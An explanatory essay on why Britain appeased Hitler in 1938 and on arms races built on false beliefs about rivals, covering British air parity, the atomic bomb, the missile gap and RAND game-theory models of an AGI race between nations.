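Officials had feared air attack for years before trenches appeared in the parks. On 20 September General Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, sent the Cabinet a secret note on whether to fight now or later. According to the National Archives' *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet*, he reasoned that if Germany absorbed Czechoslovakia, it would gain prestige and war potential, and could probably put a stronger army in the field against Britain and France. It might also keep its lead in bombers. But Britain could catch up in air defence, or at least greatly narrow the gap, and so substantially reduce "Germany's only chance of a rapid decision". Ismay concluded that time was on Britain's side and that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months.

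The note's whole argument for waiting depends on the belief in a knock-out blow. Without that belief, only the growth of the German army remains, which was a reason not to wait. An adviser who knew that the Luftwaffe could not defeat Britain from German airfields might have recommended fighting in 1938 on the same facts. However, Ismay wrote the note after the Cabinet had accepted the transfer of territory, so it can only have strengthened a decision ministers had already made.

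Ministers' own words are less clear. The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1938) records a discussion on 19 September about whether to guarantee what would remain of Czechoslovakia. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war minister, called the proposed settlement "a postponement of the evil day". Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the navy, found the prospect of war "so appalling" that he thought postponement was right. He may have been thinking of bombers, but anyone who remembered 1914–18 could have said the same. Wilson's notes for a speech defending Munich are similarly ambiguous. In them he accused Chamberlain's critics of ignoring the "mutilation and murder" that their policy might bring to millions in many countries, possibly including Britain. Peden thinks Wilson's horror of war went beyond the common fear of air attack.

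Chamberlain seems to have felt much the same. The newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook recalled that in 1939 Chamberlain believed a major war would probably be disastrous for the British Commonwealth, whatever its military outcome. A note in *References to Unpublished Sources*, part of a British official history, records that Beaverbrook told the historian this in 1955. In the bargaining model above, this belief corresponds to a high cost of fighting, *c*, rather than a high chance of losing. Heavy bombing would raise that cost, but so would bankruptcy or the loss of the empire.

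Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, provides better evidence, because he changed his mind while the air threat stayed the same. He at first agreed with concession. He seems to have been influenced by a secret intelligence report of 18 September, which listed among Germany's aims reducing central and south-eastern Europe, and later Belgium, Holland and Scandinavia, to vassal status. The report still presented handing over the Sudetenland peacefully as the only option. But after talking late on 24 September with Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, Halifax told the Cabinet that if the Czechs rejected the Godesberg terms and France fought, Britain should fight too.

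Chamberlain had told the same Cabinet a day earlier that he believed Hitler wanted the racial unity of Germany and not the domination of Europe. The fear of German bombers had not eased between the 24th and the 25th, but the two men disagreed about Hitler, and that was enough to put them on opposite sides about war. Fear of bombing made concession more attractive, but it did not oblige a minister to accept whatever Hitler demanded.

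### Conceding to Italy and Japan, and the case of France

Britain was no firmer with countries whose aircraft could not reach London than it was with Germany, which suggests that fear of the bomber was not the main cause of appeasement. It acquiesced in Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and Italy's conquest of Ethiopia in 1935–36. Chamberlain then courted Mussolini so persistently that Anthony Eden, Halifax's predecessor, resigned in February 1938.

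These concessions were still linked to the German threat. The Chiefs of Staff had told ministers in 1937 that they could not foresee a time when Britain would be strong enough to face Germany, Italy and Japan together. A government afraid of Germany therefore had good reason to make concessions to Italy and Japan. The Italian and Japanese cases show that Britain conceded for reasons besides its own exposure to bombing, but they do not show that this exposure was unimportant.

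France was also vulnerable by land, since it bordered Germany. After visiting Germany in August, the French air chief predicted that his air force would last barely two weeks. Édouard Daladier, the French premier, did not trust Hitler's assurances. According to the British Cabinet minutes, he told Chamberlain on 18 September that Hitler's real aim might be to dismember Czechoslovakia and dominate central and south-eastern Europe. Yet he agreed to the transfer of territory, after each government had spent the morning trying to make the other state its position first. A week later, Daladier and his foreign minister were evasive when Chamberlain asked what France would do if Germany invaded.

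Daladier's conduct suggests that a leader who suspects the worst of a rival can still concede if he thinks he would do badly in a war. It does not show how much the fear of bombing mattered, because French ministers also feared the German army and doubted that Britain would fight beside them. They tried to limit the damage by refusing to press the plan on the Czechs unless Britain helped to guarantee the rest of the country, and by opposing a plebiscite, which they thought would set a dangerous precedent for other minorities.

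### Explanations that do not need a bomber

Nobody in the Cabinet could explain how Britain would save Czechoslovakia. Hore-Belisha said that Britain had no way to carry out the proposed guarantee, and asked how it could fight the Poles or Hungarians if they attacked. Thomas Inskip, the minister for co-ordination of defence, had little doubt that the Chiefs of Staff would agree. Chamberlain replied that the guarantee would be useful mainly as a deterrent. Because Britain had a small army and Czechoslovakia had no coast, even with perfect air defences Britain would have had to let Germany overrun the country and then fight a long war to restore it.

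Concern about money also limited British rearmament. The Treasury regarded Britain's economic stability as a deterrent in itself, because a solvent country could outlast Germany in a long war, and it wanted to limit the armed forces to what taxes could eventually support. In February 1938 Inskip recommended higher defence spending, but only to the level possible without government controls on industry and labour. *When states appease* (2014) argues that Chamberlain also faced strong partisan and electoral pressure to spend at home, and that appeasement let him reduce the German danger without giving up his domestic plans. This argument can explain Britain's weakness in 1938 better than it can explain the choices of that September, when it was too late for extra spending to help.

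The Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire such as Canada and Australia, played a smaller part in the Cabinet's discussion on 19 September than one might expect. Lord Hailsham, a senior minister, feared that a guarantee would divide them from Britain, but Malcolm MacDonald, the colonial secretary, expected them not to object. According to a *Note of Meeting of U.K. and Dominions Representatives*, MacDonald told their representatives after Godesberg that Hitler's terms were disappointing because the area for immediate transfer included districts where Germans were a minority.

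Ministers who cited public opinion as a constraint had helped to form it. The Trades Union Congress had called on Britain, France and the Soviet Union to tell Hitler together how far he could go. On 17 September Chamberlain privately told a delegation of Labour leaders that French defences were weak and that the Soviet government was cautious and would act only after France had gone to war. They were shocked, and he thought the Labour Party became noticeably milder afterwards. Wilson also lobbied newspaper owners to support appeasement and warned the BBC to censor itself. By 28 September, however, Wilson was telling a German official that the public believed democratic freedom was at stake and that Britain would declare war if Hitler insisted on a military occupation.

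Ripsman and Levy (2008) offer the explanation closest to Ismay's note. In *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, they argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and expected appeasement to delay war, not prevent it. The balance of power had shifted to Germany by 1936, but these leaders thought rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade. Ismay plainly reasoned this way, as did the ministers who spoke of postponing the evil day.

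Chamberlain fits this account less well, because he used the delay to rearm while hoping that rearmament would prove unnecessary. He told colleagues that he believed Hitler, and after Munich he hoped for an agreement to limit arms. When the Air Ministry asked for a much larger programme that autumn, Wilson warned that putting the aircraft industry on a war footing would seem to sabotage the declaration of peaceful intent that Chamberlain and Hitler had signed at Munich. The Cabinet gave priority to fighters, in line with Ismay's argument, but ordered only enough bombers to keep factories and workers busy.

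### Conceding to a rival whose aims are unknown

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, models Britain's problem with Hitler as that of a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's aims. The declining state would rather satisfy limited aims than fight. If the aims are unlimited, it would rather fight, and sooner rather than later because it is losing strength. The choice is hard because the state must make it before it knows which kind of rival it faces.

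A two-year example with invented numbers shows how a defender's choice between concession and war depends on its beliefs. The defender holds a prize worth 1, and the rival demands 0.2 of it. If the rival has limited aims, it will stop there, leaving the defender with 0.8. If its aims are unlimited, it will take the 0.2 and come back for the rest next year. War now is worth 0.4 to the defender, but war next year is worth only 0.2, because the rival will have grown stronger and will already hold what the defender conceded.

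Let *q* be the defender's estimate of the probability that the rival's aims are unlimited. Conceding is worth 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*, or 0.8 − 0.6*q*, which exceeds 0.4 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. So the defender should concede even if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to want everything, because an unnecessary war would do so much harm.

Fear of bombing changes the values of war, and its effect depends on whether the defender expects the danger to pass:

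| What the defender believes | War now | War next year | Concede if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special fear of bombing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% |
| Bombing will be terrible in either year | 0.2 | 0.0 | 75% |
| Bombing would be terrible now, but air defences will be ready next year | 0.2 | 0.3 | any value |

In this example, a lasting fear of the bomber makes only a modest difference. It raises the highest probability of unlimited aims at which the defender will still concede from 67 to 75 percent. A fear that the defender expects to be temporary has a much larger effect. In the last row, the defender prefers a war next year to a war now, so it should concede even if it is certain that the rival wants everything. This was Ismay's advice, and it did not depend on believing anything Hitler said, whereas Chamberlain's larger hopes of a lasting peace did.

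A defender that concedes in steps can also learn about its rival by watching whether the rival stops. But it learns nothing from a demand that either kind of rival would make. A German nationalist who wanted only German-speaking land would have asked for the Sudetenland, and so would a conqueror who wanted to get past the Czech fortifications. Asking the rival about his intentions is no better. According to the minutes of the Berchtesgaden meeting in The National Archives' *Chamberlain and Hitler 1938*, Chamberlain asked Hitler, in substance, whether "you would be satisfied with that", and Hitler replied that he did not want a lot of Czechs, which he would have said whether or not it was true.

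The steps must also leave the defender able to fight later. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, analyses bargains over things that change the two sides' future strength. The Sudetenland was one of these, because it contained most of Czechoslovakia's defences and conceding it meant losing the means to resist the next demand. Step-by-step concession makes most sense when each step is small, adds little to the rival's strength, and has a natural stopping point that a satisfied rival would respect. It fails when an ambitious rival can pass as a satisfied one until the defender is too weak to resist.

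Critics also commonly object that a concession shows weakness and invites new demands, from the same rival or from others. Treisman (2004) argues that the usual presumption against appeasement on these grounds is far too strong. A reputation for yielding would encourage Hitler, but a war with Germany would leave Britain with fewer ships and soldiers to deter Italy and Japan.

Powell's model captures Britain's uncertainty about Hitler well, along with its willingness to fight once that uncertainty ended. The model's assumption that the defender is declining fits Munich less well. Ismay expected Britain's position to worsen on land and improve in air defence, and he gave more weight to the air because he believed that only bombers could defeat Britain quickly. The model also has a single defender, while Halifax and Chamberlain had different values of *q* by 25 September. At Godesberg, Hitler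 had rejected a plan that gave him the territory, which he had little reason to do if his aims were limited. Halifax took this as evidence about Hitler's aims, and Chamberlain did not. Finally, the defender in the model gives up something of its own, whereas Britain gave up Czech territory, which made the concession look smaller in London than in Prague.

### Fighters and radar

Ismay's promise that Britain could catch up in air defence rested on work begun long before Munich. Alexander, in *'Despised and Neglected'?*, traces it to the defence of London in 1917–18. By 1925 Britain had an integrated system in which ground observers reported raiders by telephone to a headquarters that directed the fighters. In exercises in 1931, fighters waiting on the ground intercepted 83 percent of daylight raids on London and 46 percent of night raids. Alexander thinks Baldwin was disingenuous when he said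 in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. The exercises used slow bombers and could not show how well fighters would intercept the faster ones of 1938, but they were better evidence than most of what went into the casualty forecasts.

The weak point of Britain's air defence was warning time. Fighters needed time to climb to 14,000 feet after the alarm, so planners in the 1920s set the zone where they would meet the enemy to begin thirty-five miles inland. Faster bombers would reach that zone sooner, leaving the fighters less time to climb. Radar could detect aircraft while they were still over the sea, which gave fighters time to climb and let controllers send them to the right place without constant patrols. At the time of Munich the radar chain covered little more than the approaches to the Thames, but by the outbreak of war it covered much of the east and south coasts.

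Inskip's defence review, which produced an interim report in December 1937, moved money towards fighters. The review began as an attempt to restore Treasury control over military spending, and fighters were cheaper than bombers. They also suited a strategy of surviving Germany's opening attack and winning a long war. The political scientist Barry Posen argues that civilians had to impose this defensive policy on an air force that preferred bombing. Alexander disagrees, because the RAF had many specialists in the field and had developed its air defence system continuously since the early 1920s. In both accounts, ministers still had an important role in 1937–38, because they decided how much of the new money would go to fighters.

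In the spring of 1938 the Cabinet authorized the Air Ministry to accept as many aircraft as industry could build over the next two financial years, up to 12,000. According to Peden, the gap with Germany then began to close, and British aircraft output overtook Germany's in September 1939.

### Why policy changed in 1939

Policy changed suddenly, even though air defence was improving gradually. In November 1938 MI5, the security service, warned Chamberlain that Munich had convinced Hitler that Britain was decadent and lacked the will to defend its empire. To make sure Chamberlain paid attention, MI5 officers included insults that Hitler had reportedly made about him. The National Archives' *Record revealed* cautions that Hitler may not have said everything in the report, and that disgruntled German informants may have had their own purposes. Chamberlain continued to hope for a sign that Hitler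 wanted peace.

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Prague, and Hitler could no longer claim that he wanted to rule only Germans. Within two weeks Chamberlain's government announced that it would double the Territorial Army, Britain's part-time reserve, and on 31 March it promised to support Poland if Germany threatened its independence. Treasury officials objected that doubling the Territorial Army would have no immediate military value and might make Hitler strike at once. Halifax and the chancellor, John Simon, wanted to do it anyway to impress Europe with Britain's determination, though Britain did not yet have the forces to back it up.

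The official estimate of German bombing had not fallen by then. The Air Ministry's forecast of daily tonnage was higher than in 1937, and the lower casualty rate from Spain had probably not yet reached the Home Office. Geography also kept Britain from sending an army to Poland, as it had with Czechoslovakia. Among the reasons for conceding in 1938, the belief that Hitler might be satisfied changed most in March 1939.

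Better air defences probably still mattered. In the example above, a defender that fears bombing now and expects protection next year should always wait. Once it has that protection, it no longer has that reason to wait, and the choice depends again on the rival's aims. The occupation of Prague led to a darker view of Hitler, and the fighters and radar stations made it easier to act on that view. Halifax had been ready to fight in September 1938 without the extra defences, which suggests that they were not strictly necessary. It seems less likely that Chamberlain would have guaranteed Poland if German troops had not occupied Prague, even with a full radar chain.

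### Better options and the extra year

Winston Churchill argued that Britain could have stopped Hitler in 1938 by joining France and the Soviet Union. On 31 August he proposed a joint declaration that an invasion of Czechoslovakia would raise "capital issues for all three powers". Wilson advised against it because he thought including the Soviet Union would infuriate Hitler, and he doubted that any of the three was in a position to make threats. A week later Theodor Kordt, a German diplomat acting for opponents of Hitler, came secretly to Downing Street. He asked for a public broadcast promising to help the Czechs and claimed that army leaders would move against the regime only after Hitler had suffered a diplomatic defeat. Cadogan and Halifax thought that the broadcast would destroy the chance of a peaceful settlement.

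Historians still disagree about these alternatives. In Peden's survey, Alastair Parker accepts that Chamberlain had limited options but argues that he chose conciliation over resistance whenever he had a choice. Parker thinks the best chance of deterrence was a close alliance with France that other countries, including the Soviet Union, could have joined. John Charmley doubts that countries suspicious of the Soviets would have joined, and asks whether Germany might have attacked while the alliance was still being negotiated. Donald Watt doubts that German officers would have overthrown Hitler even if Chamberlain had stood firm. Andrew Stedman examined several alternatives to appeasement and concluded that none would have deterred Hitler.

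Stedman's conclusion, if correct, rebuts the charge that Chamberlain could have prevented war, but it leaves open whether Britain should have fought in 1938. The Labour politician Hugh Dalton thought it should have. In memoirs excerpted in Bloomsbury's *Munich and appeasement*, he wrote that Britain had "lost a precious year". In his account, it also lost a Czech army of a million and a half men behind strong fortifications, a powerful arms industry and an air force. Attacking Czechoslovakia would have tied down much of the German army and air force, he argued, and Germany would have needed more troops to guard its French and Polish frontiers.

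Chamberlain's defenders can point to the fighters and radar stations that Britain gained. Charmley adds that if Britain had built aircraft faster in the mid-1930s, as Churchill wanted, it would have had more obsolescent machines that were useless by the summer of 1940. But Germany could not yet mount the air attack that Britain lacked protection against in 1938, as General Felmy had told his superiors. The extra defences became vital in 1940, when the Luftwaffe had airfields across the Channel.

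Germany gained those airfields by defeating France, after a year in which it had absorbed Czech resources and no longer had to fight the Czech army. Alexander credits Britain's defensive strategy, which avoided sending a large army to the Continent, with winning the Battle of Britain. But he thinks the same strategy helped Germany defeat France, and that the battle would not have happened if France had held out. The value of the extra year therefore depends on whether France would have survived a war that began in 1938.

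## Arms racing against a capability the rival may not have

By the time of Munich, Britain had been in an air arms race with Germany for four years. Its ministers conceded territory and built aircraft at the same time, in both cases partly because they overestimated Germany's bombers. Arming looks safer than appeasement because it concedes nothing, but the rival may see the new programme as a threat and respond with its own. Both sides can then end up with a weapon that one had wrongly believed the other already had.

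### How a belief becomes a programme

A race usually begins with partial evidence of the rival's work, such as a test, a new factory or a boast. Weapons take years to build, so planners can't wait to see what the rival has and must guess what it will have when their own weapon is ready. They have a reason to guess high, because nobody wants to be blamed for a shortfall. The government then announces a programme, funds it and builds factories. The rival can observe much of this, but not the motive behind it. If the rival speeds up its own work in response, the first government's analysts will conclude that their guess was right.

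An arms race can arise from what political scientists call a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, and the other's reaction leaves both worse off. This can happen even if neither side wants superiority. Suppose two air forces have 100 bombers each, each wants only to match the other, and each overestimates the other by 20 percent. The first builds up to 120. The second estimates that force at 144 and builds up to 144. After four such moves, the larger force has passed 200. If one side has accurate intelligence, the forces still grow, but by 20 percent with every two moves instead of 44 percent.

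The consequences of a false belief depend on the purpose of the race. A government that races to deter builds enough to punish an attack, and it wastes its money if the rival isn't frightened. One that races to be first tries to get a new weapon before anyone else. If it is wrong about the rival, it may create a weapon that nobody else was about to build. A government can also race to defend itself, with fighters, radar or shelters. This can also waste money, but it gives the rival the least reason to respond.

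### British air parity, 1934–1939

Britain initially joined the air arms race to deter attack. In March 1934 Stanley Baldwin promised that British air power would no longer be inferior to that of any country within striking distance. Disarmament talks were failing, and a member of Parliament agreed with Churchill that Britain should next declare that it would achieve parity (Hansard, 1934). In *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, Overy (1992) attributes the failure of the talks partly to mutual distrust and doubts about verification. Governments also worried about harming civil aviation, France refused Germany equal treatment, and Britain wanted to keep bombers for policing its empire.

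In July 1934 the Cabinet approved 41½ new squadrons over five years, at an estimated cost of £20 million, according to Air of Authority's *Expansion Schemes*. The official RAF history, in *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, describes most of this expansion as being for show, because the scheme set aside only £1.2 million for reserves. A ministerial committee had predicted that the "mere announcement" of a large increase would deter Germany, but Hitler sped up German rearmament.

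*The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'* shows that Hitler's claim in March 1935 to air parity with Britain was implausible. Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December 1934 and was building about 200 aircraft of all types a month, including trainers and civil machines, so it can't have had more than 1,000 operational aircraft by March. The RAF had at least 3,000, counting reserves. The Air Staff correctly told ministers that Britain was still considerably stronger, but the Cabinet preferred to believe Hitler. On 22 May 1935 Baldwin told the Commons that his earlier forecast of German growth had been "completely wrong" and that the only facts he had came from Hitler.

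Hitler's words also helped set the size of the British programme. He had said he wanted parity with the other Western powers, and Baldwin said this confirmed the basis of British air plans (Hansard, *Defence Policy*, 1935). Officials credited France with 1,500 first-line aircraft (those in operational squadrons rather than in reserve), so the new scheme provided for 1,512 in Britain by March 1937. Time's *Great Britain* (1935) reported the scheme as Britain's reply to Hitler and put the existing force at 580.

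| Scheme | Approved | Due for completion | Home aircraft | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | July 1934 | March 1939 | 1,252 | 336 |
| C | May 1935 | March 1937 | 1,512 | 420 |
| F | February 1936 | March 1939 | 1,736 | 420 |
| L | April 1938 | March 1940 | 2,378 | 608 |
| M | November 1938 | March 1942 | 2,549 | 800 |

In 1935 the Cabinet rejected accurate information about German air strength and believed a lie about how strong Germany was that March. The mistake probably improved British policy, because it left ministers with a more accurate view of Germany's future strength than the Air Staff had. The Air Staff was right about current German strength but too relaxed about the future. It wanted until 1939 to reach 1,500 aircraft, because it thought the Germans would need two years after 1937 to make a force of that size ready for war.

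Better information arrived in 1936. *Understanding Optimism* (Wang 2026), drawing on the historian Wesley Wark, describes reports from Malcolm Christie, a former air attaché in Berlin with an informant close to the German Air Ministry. Christie reported that Germany planned to have 11,800 aircraft of all kinds by 1938; the actual plan was for 11,732. By September, British planners had concluded that they could not reach parity by 1939. Although an accurate report had ended the hope of parity, Britain continued the arms race. Even after the turn towards fighters, Scheme M planned for 1,360 heavy bombers and 800 fighters.

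Parity remained a political promise for longer. In March 1938 an MP asked Chamberlain whether the current programme would still deliver it, and Chamberlain put off his answer to a later speech (Hansard, 1938). When war came, Britain had 1,476 first-line aircraft at home and Germany had 3,609. These counts are a poor guide to strength. The RAF's worldwide first line fell from 1,982 to 1,911 in the year after Munich, while the force was getting stronger. According to notes reproduced by HyperWar, it fell because the RAF had withdrawn obsolescent aircraft and moved some bomber squadrons into reserve and training.

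The British bombers also failed as a deterrent, and more of them would not have helped, because the Germans had less faith in bombing than the British did. Most German air planners did not think that bombing could decide a war with the aircraft of the 1930s, according to Overy, and the Luftwaffe's manual forbade attacks on cities to terrorize civilians. German leaders could not believe that the RAF was any more capable than their own force. They were right to be sceptical. In the RAF's first strategic raid on the Ruhr, on the night of 15 May 1940, only 24 of 96 bombers even claimed to have found their targets.

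### The race for the atomic bomb

Britain raced against a German air force that was real and growing, but the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German programme that never became a serious attempt to build a bomb.

There were good reasons to fear a German atomic bomb. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy nucleus, and Hitler would have had few scruples about using a bomb. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on chain reactions. Roosevelt approved a bomb programme in October 1941. It became the Manhattan Project, whose annual spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of American GDP.

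In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a bomb program comparable to the American one. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists he consulted expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers for other things. The first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago that December, so the United States did nearly all the work of building its bomb after Germany had decided not to pursue one on that scale.

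An Allied spy with access to Speer's ministry could in principle have learned this in the summer of 1942. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed any remaining danger. The project continued, and in July Szilárd and about seventy other scientists signed a petition asking Truman to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month.

Einstein later called his part in starting the American bomb programme the greatest mistake of his life. That judgement is harsher on him and Szilárd than the order of events warrants. Germany had not yet decided against a bomb when they wrote their letter or when Roosevelt approved the programme, so there was no such decision for Washington to discover. The stronger criticism is that the work continued after its original reason had gone, by which time it had its own momentum and a second enemy.

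It is also hard to say how much difference the race made. Without the fear of a German bomb, the United States might not have spent so much on an unproven weapon, and some people think nuclear weapons would have arrived perhaps a decade later. That would have been after Stalin's death in 1953, when international control might have had a better chance. But the physics was already public, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the war, though with much help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Nobody knows how long Soviet scientists would have taken without an American design to copy, or whether another government would have built a bomb first.

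### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither report, which a committee of outside experts wrote for President Eisenhower, warned in November of a coming "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. An American missile test had failed in June 1957, and the United States did not successfully test an ICBM until November 1958.

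Daniel Ellsberg joined RAND, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, in the summer of 1958. He recalled Air Force and CIA forecasts that the Soviets would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, could have them as early as 1959 with a crash effort, and would have thousands later in the decade. Such a force might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He and another young analyst did not join RAND's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

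The Soviet leadership decided in 1958 against a large ICBM force, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the United States could photograph Soviet territory from satellites, and a new intelligence estimate showed that the supposed missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour did not exist. As Ellsberg remembered it, analysts could find only four Soviet ICBMs, all at Plesetsk, against about forty American ones, a ratio of about ten to one in favour of the United States.

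The correction also changed Ellsberg's view of Soviet aims. He reasoned that if the Soviets had been planning to disarm or blackmail the United States, they would have rushed to build missiles during the few years when it could have worked. They could have built many more but did not. Analysts had assumed that Soviet ambition would naturally lead to a large missile force, so the lack of one was also evidence about Soviet aims.

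The Americans had already made a similar mistake with bombers. Between 1954 and 1957, US intelligence analysts put the Soviet long-range bomber force in the hundreds, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviets had about thirty of their new M-4 bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all.

Here too, the false belief in a missile gap sped up the arms race more than it caused it. The United States was testing ICBMs before the Gaither report, and the Soviet lead in rocket tests was real. Fear of the gap may have brought the American build-up forward by about five years, but that figure rests on a guess about what Congress would otherwise have funded. The United States also kept building missiles after the gap was disproved in 1961, so fear of it cannot have been the only motive.

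The truth did not calm things down at once. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the Americans knew they were ahead in nuclear strength. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier, and the speech may have looked like a deliberate humiliation. A year later the two countries came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hitler had gained from his bluff for several years, but Khrushchev's bluff gave the Americans a reason to build the force that exposed his weakness.

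### What can stop the cycle

In all three cases, the rival contributed surprisingly little to the race. Germany rearmed for its own purposes, hardly reacted to British bombers and did not respond to the Manhattan Project at all. The Soviet missile build-up came several years after the American one. A government that believes it is in a race can produce many of the effects of one even if its rival does little to compete.

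Accurate information is therefore the most direct remedy, but only if people believe it. Baldwin's colleagues had a good estimate and believed Hitler instead. Restraint by the rival also has to be believed. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons. Partly for that reason, they broke it themselves and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

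Arms agreements work better when each side can check on the other. According to Wang, the British Cabinet considered a pact in May 1935 to hold the British, French, German and Italian air forces at parity, but dropped the idea because France and Italy would not take part. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit nuclear arms in 1972, when both could count missile launchers by satellite. A government can also switch to weapons that worry its rival less, as Britain partly did when it gave fighters a larger role.

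### RAND's model of a race to artificial general intelligence

RAND now studies AI with some of the game theory that it applied to nuclear weapons. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI first. Four quantities determine the result:

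- *A* is the benefit to the country that develops AGI first.
- *B* is the smaller benefit to the other country, which adopts AGI after its rival has developed it.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and one half.
- *c* is a cost that both countries pay if either accelerates, whoever comes first. It covers misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers.

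If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from one half to 1 − *x*. This gain from speed is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Accelerating also brings on the cost *c* if the rival is holding back, but if the rival is already accelerating, both countries will incur *c* whether or not the first one joins in.

If the gain from speed is larger than *c*, the countries are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, though both would prefer that neither accelerate. If *c* is larger, they are in a *coordination game*, in which each does best by holding back if its rival holds back and accelerating if its rival accelerates.

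Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The gain from speed is 0.25 × 80, or 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high shared cost.

| What the two countries do | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 70 | 50 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At a cost of 10, a country should accelerate whether its rival is cautious (for a payoff of 70 rather than 60) or fast (50 rather than 30). At a cost of 30, it should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same.

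Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the benefits and risks in the same way, which leaves out the kind of mistake that drove the missile gap. But one can use their payoffs to work out how much such a mistake would matter. In the high-cost case, let *r* be the probability that the rival is accelerating. Holding back is worth 60 − 50*r* and accelerating is worth 50 − 20*r*, so a country should hold back only if *r* is below one third. A government that wrongly thinks there is an even chance of a secret rival programme should accelerate, even though both countries would be better off at the baseline pace. If the rival notices, it has a good reason to accelerate too.

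### When the race lasts several rounds

AGI may take years, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until it arrives. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country must stick to one pace, it will hold back in the low-cost case only if baseline development earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. That seems unlikely, since a country or company with better products usually earns more from them.

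Restraint is easier to sustain if each country can respond to what the other did before. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, and then both race permanently. Suppose also that mutual restraint and mutual racing earn the same interim returns. If *p* is 0.9, the threat of permanent racing keeps both countries cautious as long as racing alone for one round earns less than about 8.9 in extra interim returns. If *p* is 0.5, the threat fails if racing alone earns anything extra, because AGI may well arrive before the punishment does. Believing that AGI is close can therefore undermine restraint even if nothing else has changed. The threat also works only if each side can tell when the other has accelerated.

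Some of the model's other assumptions favour racing. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so the second racer never adds to the danger. If the second racer added more than 20 to the shared cost in the example, a country would do better to let its rival race alone. Abraham and colleagues list this among their simplifications, along with identical payoffs for both countries, and note that a second mover might gain from its rival's work. The model also assumes that each government controls the pace of its companies and that neither country can interfere with the other.

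*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds that last possibility. In Root's opening game between the United States and China, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each side's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. The competition becomes less stable when he adds repeated play, preemptive strikes or "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Repetition can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues, so its effect apparently depends on what the players can do to each other. In both models, shared dangers can make cooperation worthwhile.

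Other RAND researchers propose options besides speeding up or slowing down AI development. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a defensive kind of racing, in which the United States becomes more resilient and develops counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, however fast AI develops. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the rivals.

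### Racing as insurance

It can be sensible for a government to arm against a weapon that its rival turns out not to have. Suppose a government sees a 10 percent chance that a rival will get a decisive weapon, would lose 100 if that happened while it was unprepared, and can remove the danger by spending 5. Its expected loss without arming is 10, so it should arm, even though the spending will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. This reasoning supports Roosevelt's decision in 1941 to pursue an atomic bomb, because a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe and he could not rule it out.

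An arms race can also do harm that isn't in the programme's budget, because the rival responds or the new weapon is dangerous. If the expected harm is 8, adding it to the budget brings the total to 13, and arming is no longer worthwhile as insurance. In RAND's model, *c* is a harm of this kind. Such harm is easy to leave out of a budget because much of it falls on other countries or arrives years later.

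The insurance argument also justifies paying to find out whether the rival has the capability. In the example, an investigation that settled the question before the government spent anything would be worth up to 4.5, almost as much as the programme itself. A programme can also continue after it is no longer justified. A 10 percent danger may justify starting one that a 1 percent danger doesn't justify continuing, but by the time the danger has fallen, the programme has employees, contractors and perhaps new uses.

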